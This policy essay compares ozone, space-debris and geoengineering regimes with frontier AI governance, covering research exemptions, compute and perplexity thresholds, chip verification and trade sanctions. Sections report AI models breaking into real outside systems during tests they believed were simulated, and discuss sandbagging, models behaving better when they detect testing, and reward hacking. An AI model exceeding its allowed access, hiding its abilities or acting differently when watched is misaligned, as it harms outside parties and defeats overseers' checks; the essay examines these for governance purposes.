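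The case for putting the burden of proof on developers has too little legal support. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues cite advisory opinions from three international courts, which carry weight but do not bind states as a judgment would. Of the three, only the Inter-American Court of Human Rights expressly reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters, and its authority does not extend beyond the Americas.

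Supporters of field research accept much of the claim about scale. In *Field experiments on solar geoengineering*, Keith, Duren and MacMartin (2014) estimated that measuring the climate's response might take a forcing of about 0.1 watts per square metre for a decade. That is ten times the level at which Parson and Keith's moratorium would begin. Keith and colleagues conceded that such a test might not differ meaningfully from gradual deployment.

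They also explained that much smaller tests can improve the chemistry in climate models. These models divide the atmosphere into boxes tens of kilometres wide and must approximate what happens inside each box. Most of the uncertainty about how a new kind of particle would affect ozone comes from chemistry at this small scale, and some useful experiments would need less than a kilogram of material. Better chemistry would improve the models' global predictions but leave other uncertainties, such as how rainfall would shift.

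The ban on outdoor experiments doesn't follow from the argument as it stands. A test might show that SAI is dangerous even if it cannot show that SAI is safe. If a kilogram of some new particle destroyed far more ozone than expected, governments would have a strong reason to reject that particle, and would want to know this before another country or a company used it. Such a result could be as useful to opponents of deployment as to anyone else.

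Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues have a better, political reason for opposing experiments. They argue that the worst risks concern who would control the planet's temperature and what recourse people harmed by it would have, which no experiment can settle. Research also creates careers, patents and budgets that create pressure to use the technology. The evidence for this pressure is mixed. Protest and delay helped to end the Harvard project after ten years, but Stardust has attracted far more money than that project needed.

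The case for public research rests partly on the risks of not doing it. Symes, who directs ARIA's programme, warns that governments might otherwise deploy these technologies without proper public scrutiny. In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, the Ghanaian climate scientist Kwesi Quagraine distinguishes a lack of sufficient evidence on SRM from evidence that rules it out. He argues that if the public concludes that science has already rejected SRM, African researchers will lose their funding while work continues in richer countries. A 2025 UNEP issues note found that institutions in high-income countries receive more than 98% of the funding for this research.

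Quagraine's point is persuasive for modelling, monitoring and small studies of particle chemistry. It is weaker for large experiments, because better African science would not give African governments a veto over them. A narrow exemption for small, public and fully reported tests therefore seems defensible for SRM, provided nobody treats a series of them as permission for a larger one.

### When the experiment is the hazard

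A solar geoengineering experiment that releases a kilogram of chalk dust from a balloon is too small to cool the planet. Frontier AI has no equivalent experiment, because a developer has to train a more capable model to know exactly what it can do. Once the model is trained, thieves can steal it and the developer can put it to use immediately.

Once a model has been trained, only decisions about access separate research from deployment, and developers usually widen access gradually, from their own engineers to selected testers and then to customers. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 as a "research preview", and by a widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users about two months later. Regulators applying a law that exempted work done for research purposes would have had trouble deciding when the research stopped.

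The European Union's AI Act exempts AI models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any other model or system until its developer sells it or puts it into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. This works for most of the products lawmakers had in mind. For example, software that ranks job applicants can't treat anyone unfairly while it is still in the laboratory.

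A frontier model can do harm before anyone sells it, yet the preamble to the EU AI Act suggests that some purely internal uses fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. A developer must still notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will exceed 10²⁵ training operations, so regulators may find out about a large training run well before it ends. But the Act's main safety duties apply to models that reach the market.

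MIRI's draft treaty takes nearly the opposite approach. Besides limiting the size of training runs, it would restrict research into more efficient training methods, training spread across many sites and better AI chips, however little computing power that research used. MIRI's reason is that an exemption for small experiments would undermine the rest of the treaty. If a new method made training ten times more efficient, a developer could use 10²³ operations to build a model that once needed 10²⁴, and a limit of 10²⁴ would permit models that it was meant to prevent.

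Enforcing the restrictions on AI research in MIRI's draft treaty would be intrusive. Someone can work out a better training method on a whiteboard and test it on a few chips, so inspectors would have to question researchers and monitor what they publish. Governments could abuse these powers, and many scientists would resist them even if they shared MIRI's fears. The draft would let the treaty's institutions authorise exceptions, for instance for safety evaluations or medical systems, but officials would then have to judge which research is dangerous before anyone has done it.

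### Making room for safety work

Most people who want to restrain AI would exempt research that makes it safer, but such research often makes AI more useful too. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, published a way to train AI systems on human judgments about which of two behaviours is better. Developers later used this method to turn language models that only continued a text into helpful assistants such as ChatGPT. An exemption for safety research would have covered this work, even though it helped to start a commercial race.

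A developer could also argue that it must train a stronger model to study the dangers of stronger models. The claim may be sincere, but regulators could avoid judging that by looking at what the project produces, much as the judges in the whaling case looked at the programme's design. They could let researchers examine, attack and try to control any existing model, and require separate permission to train a more capable one. This would not catch every technique that helps both safety and business, but it would stop developers from using the exemption to train a new frontier model just by calling the work safety research.

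*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a narrower exemption, in which companies promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules. Companies' terms of service often forbid tests that reveal dangerous flaws, and outside researchers who run them risk losing their accounts or being sued. Because the exemption adds no new capability, it is closer to the Montreal Protocol's exemption for laboratory uses than anything else proposed for AI.

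### Tests that reached real systems

Testing an existing model can still be dangerous if the test is not contained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

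Nobody outside the companies knows how many such tests ran without trouble, so these cases are weak evidence of how often containment fails. But two safeguards, network isolation and the model's own caution, failed together, and problems arose at three of the best-equipped developers in the world. An exemption for research "in a controlled setting" would nominally have covered these tests. For the exemption to be meaningful, someone independent of the developer would need to check the isolation before the test begins.

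The Harvard balloon flight would have released nothing, yet it went through an advisory committee and was halted after public objections. No outside body had to approve the AI tests that reached strangers' computers. Those tests clearly had too little oversight, while the balloon may have had too much for its physical risk.

### What smaller models can teach

The claim that small tests can't show what a full-scale one would do is weaker for AI than for the climate. A small language model is a complete working system built much like a large one, whereas a kilogram of dust doesn't create a miniature climate. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It says OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most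 a thousandth of the computing power.

Other abilities were harder to foresee. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. How well a model predicts text is also a poor guide to whether it would help someone make a weapon, or obey its operators when it had a chance not to. Smaller models may lack the relevant ability, and a more capable one may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

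Staged evaluation deals with part of this problem. Developers can pause a training run, test the unfinished model and abandon it if the results are bad, without anything like termination shock. Governments could also limit how much each new model exceeds the last. If developers could at most triple the computing power at each step, they would need five steps to increase it a hundredfold, and two months of testing after each would add ten months.

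Each step would still create a model more capable than any before it, so testing afterwards cannot make the training safe. Developers would have to secure the weights and isolate the system before training began, and regulators would have to approve each step based on evidence from the previous one. This amounts to licensing each frontier model, with a true exemption only for research on existing models.

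## Limits that can be measured and tightened

A regulator who licenses frontier models one step at a time needs a way to measure the size of each step. A control variable is the quantity that a regime measures and limits, such as tonnes of a chemical or computing operations. It is rarely the harm itself. For example, governments wanted to prevent skin cancer, but factory permits could not limit the number of cases directly, so they limited production of the gases that lead to it.

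A good control variable tracks the harm, so reducing the variable reduces the harm. Outsiders can measure it without relying on the people it restrains. It is hard to improve the number while doing as much damage as before. The variable also stays valid as technology changes. Few quantities meet all four criteria, and when one falls short, regulators usually have to compensate with more inspection or more frequent revision.

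### What the Montreal Protocol limits

To limit emissions of CFCs directly, governments would have had to watch every refrigerator and spray can. Far fewer factories made the gases, and customs officers already recorded what crossed the border. The Protocol therefore limits each country's production, and also its consumption, under this formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 1,200 tonnes of CFC-11, imports 100 and exports 300 counts as having consumed 1,000 tonnes, even if some of it is still in a warehouse. Consumption is a reasonable stand-in for emissions because most of the gas eventually escapes. Governments may subtract whatever they destroy and any CFCs that factories use up in making other chemicals. Emissions from that second use have turned out to be higher than negotiators assumed.

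The treaty weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is how much ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 has a weight of 1.0 and CFC-113 has 0.8. A country that consumes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 of CFC-113 therefore consumes 1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8, or 1,400 weighted tonnes. If it has to cut that by 20%, or 280 weighted tonnes, it can give up 280 tonnes of CFC-11, 350 tonnes of CFC-113 or some mixture. This let each government start with the chemicals its industries found cheapest to replace.

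Yahav and colleagues credit much of the Protocol's success to its setting limits on the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals rather than on the thickness of the ozone layer. The ozone layer's thickness varies with the weather, and measuring it could not show which country had broken its promise. Production and consumption are easier to check. Each government reports its own figures, but one country's exports should match another's imports, and scientists can compare the world total with what they measure in the atmosphere.

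The formula does miss gas that people already own. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley et al., 2020) examines the CFCs still sealed inside old equipment, some of which lasts for decades. These stores keep leaking after production has stopped, so a country can have substantial emissions while its consumption is zero. They also make illegal production harder to detect, because outsiders may attribute its emissions to old refrigerators.

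### How the limits became tighter

The 1987 treaty set fairly mild limits. Richer countries had to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. But the parties had to review the limits at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels. Today one panel covers the state of the atmosphere, another the effects of ultraviolet light on health and nature, and a third the substitutes and their cost.

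The panel on substitutes probably did as much for the treaty as the atmospheric scientists. A government that hears only that the danger is worse than expected may still refuse to act because its industry has no alternative. That refusal is harder to defend once engineers from the industry report that an alternative exists. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. They can tighten limits on a listed chemical by a vote that binds all parties, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country ratifies separately.

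In 2016, at Kigali in Rwanda, the parties to the Montreal Protocol amended it to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the parties kept the consumption formula and weighted HFCs by their warming effect. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

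### The illegal CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to blow insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, and the Protocol's worldwide phase-out took full effect in 2010. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) found that measurements of the air were inconsistent with those reports. At remote stations, the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, but only about half as fast afterwards. The paper estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or 25%.

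The decline could have slowed without any new production if the circulation of the stratosphere had changed or builders had been demolishing more old foam. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, as it would if there were a new source in the industrial north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases. In the team's modelling, changes in the stratosphere could account for at most half of the apparent increase in emissions.

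Two stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, happened to lie downwind of the main source. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how scientists fed weather data into computer models that simulate the paths of pollution plumes, and worked out which sources would best explain the stations' measurements. Most of the extra gas came from Shandong, Hebei and the provinces around them. Between 2014 and 2017, emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher than before, roughly half of the global increase that Montzka's team had estimated.

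The measurements could not show which industry was responsible, so people had to visit factories to find out. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that Chinese foam makers were still using CFC-11. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, about 10,000 tonnes less than in 2014–2017 and slightly less than before the rise. Because of the illegal production, eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than it did before 2013, mostly in foam that will leak for decades.

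Scientists published the increase about five years after it began, and emissions fell about a year later, a delay the ozone layer could tolerate. The decisive advantage was that governments' reported tonnes could be checked against measurements of the gas in neighbouring countries' air, which did not depend on anybody's honesty. Even so, the rest of the global increase remained unexplained, partly because many industrial regions have no suitable station nearby. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

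### Years in orbit

Debris rules usually limit the time a dead satellite stays in orbit. NASA adopted a limit of twenty-five years in the 1990s, and the main space agencies wrote it into joint guidelines in 2002. The limit was a compromise, because a satellite at 700 kilometres needs fuel to lower its orbit enough for drag to bring it down in time, and every kilogram of fuel takes the place of useful payload.

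NASA modelling had suggested that cutting the period to five years would reduce debris over two centuries by only about a tenth, and that it mattered more whether operators complied at all. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was right to make the cut anyway, because companies were planning constellations of thousands of satellites and could not leave each of them up for 25 years.

Compliance with the older norm has improved. The European Space Agency's 2025 environment report found that about 90% of rocket stages in low orbit now leave it within twenty-five years, and about 80% within five. Satellites complied much less often until operators began launching large constellations into low orbits, with satellites that descend under their own power or fall quickly if they fail.

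These figures are partly forecasts. The five-year rule covers satellites launched since 29 September 2024, so no operator can miss the deadline before late 2029, and a satellite that stopped working in 2010 has until 2035 to meet the older 25-year norm. Analysts therefore track each object by radar and calculate when it will come down. Outsiders can do this as well as the operator, which makes debris easy to monitor, but an active sun expands the upper atmosphere and can change the predicted date by years.

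A limit on each satellite also does not cap the total. If 200 dead satellites stay up for 25 years each, they add 5,000 satellite-years of risk, the same as 1,000 that stay up for five years each. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by limiting each country's total. Most satellites eventually burn up, releasing metal particles into the upper atmosphere. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that, according to research, leaks of chemical raw materials and space debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. A rule that brings satellites down sooner may therefore move part of the harm from orbit to the ozone layer.

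The first American fine for failed disposal involved a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. Satellites there are too high to bring down, so operators push them into a graveyard orbit above the working ones. The television company Dish had promised the FCC that it would raise its EchoStar-7 satellite by 300 kilometres, but in early 2022 it discovered that the satellite was nearly out of fuel, and it managed only about 122. In October 2023 the FCC fined the company $150,000, roughly a hundred-thousandth of its annual revenue. A fine that small costs less than the fuel, but a regulator that can refuse the next licence has a stronger threat.

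As of 2026, still no treaty sets a deadline for disposal. The FCC's five-year limit applies to American licensees and to foreign operators that want to serve American customers. The European Space Agency has applied a five-year limit to its own new missions since 2023. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a Space Act that would impose binding debris rules from 2030 on operators serving the European market. Elsewhere the twenty-five-year norm is mostly voluntary.

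### Cooling as a quantity

A treaty on SAI could limit the sulphur each country releases, the temperature of the planet or something in between. Yahav and colleagues propose limiting the cooling effect of the particle layer, measured in watts per square metre. People care about temperature, but greenhouse gases, volcanoes and ordinary weather change it too, so nobody could identify a breach from temperature readings. Instruments can measure the amount of material in the stratosphere. For the particles Yahav and colleagues have in mind, a layer of about 7 million tonnes would reflect 1 watt per square metre.

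Measuring the layer also works better than measuring the sunlight that leaves the planet. Yahav and colleagues estimate that instruments measuring the Earth's energy balance can detect only changes of about 0.7 watts per square metre or more. A system of these instruments costs $1 to 3 billion. A satellite that observes the sun through the edge of the atmosphere costs perhaps a tenth as much and can detect far thinner layers.

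Manufacturers would add traces of harmless elements or isotopes to the particles, in a pattern unique to each batch, to show who released them. Unlike a ship's transponder, this label could not be switched off to hide from inspectors. With 20 markers at any of 10 levels there are 10²⁰ possible patterns, far more than the 10 to 100 million batches a programme might produce in a year. A second signature, known only to the treaty's authority and its laboratories, would reveal anyone who copied a published pattern.

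Three of the four authors work for Stardust, and the fourth, the Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman, advises it. Their scheme depends on manufactured solid particles, which Stardust develops. It would not work with sulphur dioxide, which forms particles only after release. A treaty built on tagging would therefore make the company's product close to compulsory. Governments should want somebody without a stake to test whether tags survive a year in the stratosphere, although the authors' ties to Stardust don't make the physics wrong. The paper itself leaves the question of tag survival to trials.

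Tags also cannot identify a state that stays outside the scheme and uses plain sulphur dioxide, whose particles would look much like a volcano's. Yahav and colleagues accept that if a small secret programme used untagged particles, their discovery would only narrow down the suspects, and investigators would then need intelligence or diplomacy. A large programme would be easier to detect. The satellites they describe can detect a change in the layer equivalent to between a few thousandths and a few hundredths of a watt per square metre, by the usual rule of thumb for volcanic particles. Anyone trying to cool the planet noticeably would have to exceed that many times over, using a fleet of aircraft that other governments could see. Secret tests of a few tonnes would probably go unnoticed, but they would be too small to cool the planet.

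Yahav and colleagues also describe nuclear testing as a warning. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's network of more than 300 monitoring stations detected all six North Korean tests, but the treaty has still not entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not done so.

### Counting training operations

Lawmakers who wanted a numerical threshold for AI mostly based it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. Unlike any other candidate measure for AI, training compute can be calculated before training begins, so regulators can require a licence based on it before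 the danger exists.

Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these laws are based on the assumption that developers improve models mainly by making this first stage of training larger. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that developers now use computing power to produce artificial training data and to teach small models to imitate large ones, and that this computing power often goes uncounted.

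Better methods also reduce the operations needed for a given capability, by about threefold to sixfold a year according to published estimates. At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ ÷ 6²) in two years. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would then no longer cover it. The 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty would permit it after a little more than two and a half years.

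California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures that Anthropic published that December. The figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵.

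Regulators can lower a threshold for training compute every year, but each reduction subjects more developers to the rule. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10²⁶ operations cost about $110 million, which only large companies can spend on one training run. At the same price, 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations cost about $3 million, which many start-ups and some universities can afford. By contrast, the number of CFC plants fell as ozone regulators tightened their limits.

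### Scores on tests

If capability is the danger, regulators might limit it by setting a maximum score on a set of tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A cap on scores would apply to the finished model, however it was made.

The scale has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, and the distances depend on the statistical model behind the scale. People also choose and write benchmarks in response to what current AI models can do, so a limit of 180 points would lack the fixed physical meaning of 1,400 weighted tonnes. Regulators could do better with specific tests that have some meaning of their own, such as whether a model can break into a defended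 network without help.

Tests also become outdated. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve. Calibrating a task that takes a skilled person 200 hours requires paying skilled people for 200 hours each, and the models may have improved again by the time they finish.

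A developer facing a limit would also want a low score, whereas benchmarks came into use among developers who wanted high ones. The developer could train the model to fail certain questions, or test it without the software tools that customers will give it. The score is also available only after training, when thieves can already steal the weights.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that comes between the other two. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Each time, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens its loss is

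*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At one quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. Lower numbers mean better prediction.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers adopt common limits and each promise not to cross one until they have reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for agreed limits with safeguards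 before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Loss is an attractive measure because it sums up broad ability in one number and, unlike a benchmark, has no maximum score for models to reach. It would also reflect the efficiency gains that make a compute threshold less effective, at least those that improve pretraining. Developers know a model's loss before they begin reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

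That later stage is the subject of Kaplan's first objection. He accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but argues that as a limit it misses everything reinforcement learning adds. His evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reproduces them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
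| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also notes the gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. He took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts each model's Epoch score from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall. If this holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

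It might slow them much less. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and o3 scored 22 points higher on a closely related scale with almost no change in loss. That jump was unusual because companies had just discovered how well reinforcement learning worked for reasoning. But under a cap, every leading developer would be looking for the next such discovery. Ivanov doubts that his result would carry over to that situation.

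Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without harming the finished product. Customers never see the loss, so a company could change the last part of pretraining or switch to a slightly different training goal. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can otherwise be as capable as you like. By contrast, a company that wants a lower score on a test of the finished model has to make the model worse or hide what it can do, and an auditor might detect the hiding.

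The third objection is that a cap would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He cites scores for misaligned behaviour in four Claude models that went through this later training together, which improve from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, because there are only four models, all from one company, and the largest was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well only because it was being tested. Kaplan concedes the point about test recognition. He also concedes that better pretraining has its own danger, because models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down where people could read it.

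His first two objections are strong against a limit on loss alone. But Pachocki proposed limits that combine loss with other measurements, and Kaplan also wants to keep loss as an early warning, alongside tests of the finished model, so the two companies are closer than their exchange suggests. The harder problem is comparing losses between companies. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, yet the two models perform similarly on tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, explains that loss scores depend on the test text and on how each company splits text into tokens.

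Part of this problem has a simple remedy, which is to measure loss per character instead of per token. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.2 per token and its tokens average 4 characters, while another has a loss of 1.0 per token and its tokens average 3. The first model is better, because its loss per character is 0.30 and the second's is 0.33. Ivanov made a correction of this sort. Companies would also have to use the same test text, and an outside body would need to keep it secret so that nobody could train on it.

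### Checking what developers report

Air sampling can't detect a training run, so a regulator who wants an independent check on AI has to look at chips, which are physical, expensive and made by few companies. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), and much later work builds on it. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on, and the developer keeps a full record of its training, including the data. Inspectors then pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, and rerun a short piece of the training to check whether it produces the weights in the record.

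Random checks can detect a forbidden run even when inspectors examine only a small share of chips. If the run uses a fraction *f* of all chips and inspectors examine *s* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one chip used in the run is 1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ. For a run on 1% of the chips, 300 inspections give a 95% chance. But this assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are, and smuggled chips would not be in the sample. Engineers are therefore working on ways to locate chips. A chip that answers a coded message within a thousandth of a second can be at most 150 kilometres from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to report where its chips are.

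Nobody has tried the complete scheme between rival states, and most chips now in use lack the secure recording it needs. It has also become harder to say what inspectors should look for, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, which looks very much like serving customers. Yahav and colleagues observe a similar weakness in international nuclear inspections, which have worked well for material that states declare but badly for sites that they hide.

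Loss and test scores require closer access, since someone has to work inside the company and run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators will have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and will also check how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. METR has already made one such visit. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

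The motive is understandable, and METR disclosed that the deletions had happened. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement, whereas other scientists could check Montzka's by measuring CFC-11 themselves. An inspectorate that reports to several governments might see what the public cannot, as nuclear inspectors do, but American and Chinese companies would each have to trust it not to pass their methods to the other side.

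### How often to revise a limit

The Montreal Protocol's four-year assessment cycle would be far too slow for AI. If training became six times as efficient each year, a compute limit set at one assessment would be too loose by a factor of about 1,300 (6⁴) by the next. Governments have scientific assessments of AI, including the yearly *International AI Safety Report*, but no international limit that they could use those assessments to tighten.

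One solution is to write the tightening into the rule. A compute threshold could fall by a set fraction every six months unless an expert panel showed that efficiency had grown faster or slower than expected. The parties would negotiate the rate once, and the limit would keep falling during any later negotiations. Because a falling threshold covers ever smaller developers, it should be used only to determine who must submit to testing. Permission to go ahead would depend on tests of the finished model by people with access to the company's internal workings.

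## Pressure and payment for states that stay out

A limit binds only the states that accept it, however often it is lowered. When a danger is local, other countries can let a state that refuses the limit bear the consequences, but a no-opt-out risk affects them too. A country that keeps making CFCs thins the ozone layer over everybody, and factories that close in member states may reopen there. Members therefore have to make staying out less attractive than joining, and they have four main ways to do it.

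| Instrument | What members do | Condition it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restriction | Stop trading certain goods with outsiders | Outsiders value the trade more than their freedom from the rules |
| Payment | Cover the cost of joining, or share the benefits | Somebody can calculate the cost and afford it |
| Control of a bottleneck | Withhold something outsiders need | Few suppliers exist, they cooperate, and outsiders can't soon replace them |
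| Threatened countermeasures | Promise to undo or disrupt the activity | Outsiders believe the threat, and carrying it out would not be worse than the activity |

### Montreal's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions with payment. Under *Article 4*, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from states outside the treaty from January 1990, and stop exporting them to those states from January 1993. They also agreed to ban imports from those states of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

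Negotiators considered a third ban, on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but not on a circuit board that a factory cleaned with them years ago. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that experts judged this ban unworkable and the parties never adopted it.

The bans exempt any non-party that the parties find to be obeying the limits and reporting its data, so a government could keep its trade without joining the Protocol. But a state that has joined and rejected a later amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals in that amendment. For HFCs, the trade bans start only in 2033.

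### More time, and a fund

Developing countries had a good argument for staying out. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90% of its CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India planned to expand its own CFC production and at first resisted joining.

The 1987 text gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a ten-year delay. They could increase their consumption up to a ceiling in the meantime, but eventually had to make the same cuts. In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. Its initial budget was $160 million for 1991–1993. The parties had agreed to add up to $80 million if more developing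 countries joined, with China and India mainly in mind. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The budget for the next three years was $510 million. The Fund has granted a total of $4.5 billion to 144 countries for more than 10,000 projects, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. It now also pays for cutting HFCs, and its future is less secure. The Protocol's technology and economics panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the negotiations. Governments approved $695 million in November 2026, a little over half of the panel's lowest figure, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

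Payment also made the trade threat easier to defend. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, and a poor country that had contributed little to the problem could hardly be called one. Once the Fund covered its costs, such a country had much less reason to complain about a trade ban.

### Members that break the rules

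A state that joins and then cheats does as much damage as one that stays out. Under the Montreal Protocol, a committee of ten parties first hears the case, which a government may bring against itself, and looks for a way to bring the state back into compliance. The full meeting of the parties can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend the state's privileges under the treaty, including its right to trade in controlled chemicals as a member.

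The hardest test was Russia, which announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties supported foreign funding to close its plants, but tied their support to limits on its exports. Barrett describes the threat of trade restrictions as more implicit than explicit, and says it worked. Russia stopped its remaining CFC production at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

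### How joining became worthwhile

Barrett's explanation of the Protocol's success starts with the trade ban. The ten states from the earlier free-rider example can show how it works. There, a cut costs a state 3 and brings it a benefit of 1, so a state that acts alone loses 2. Suppose each state also gains 0.5 from trade with each of the other nine, but members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. Each state benefits from other states' cuts whether or not it joins, so that benefit doesn't affect its choice.

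| Other states that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 | 0 |

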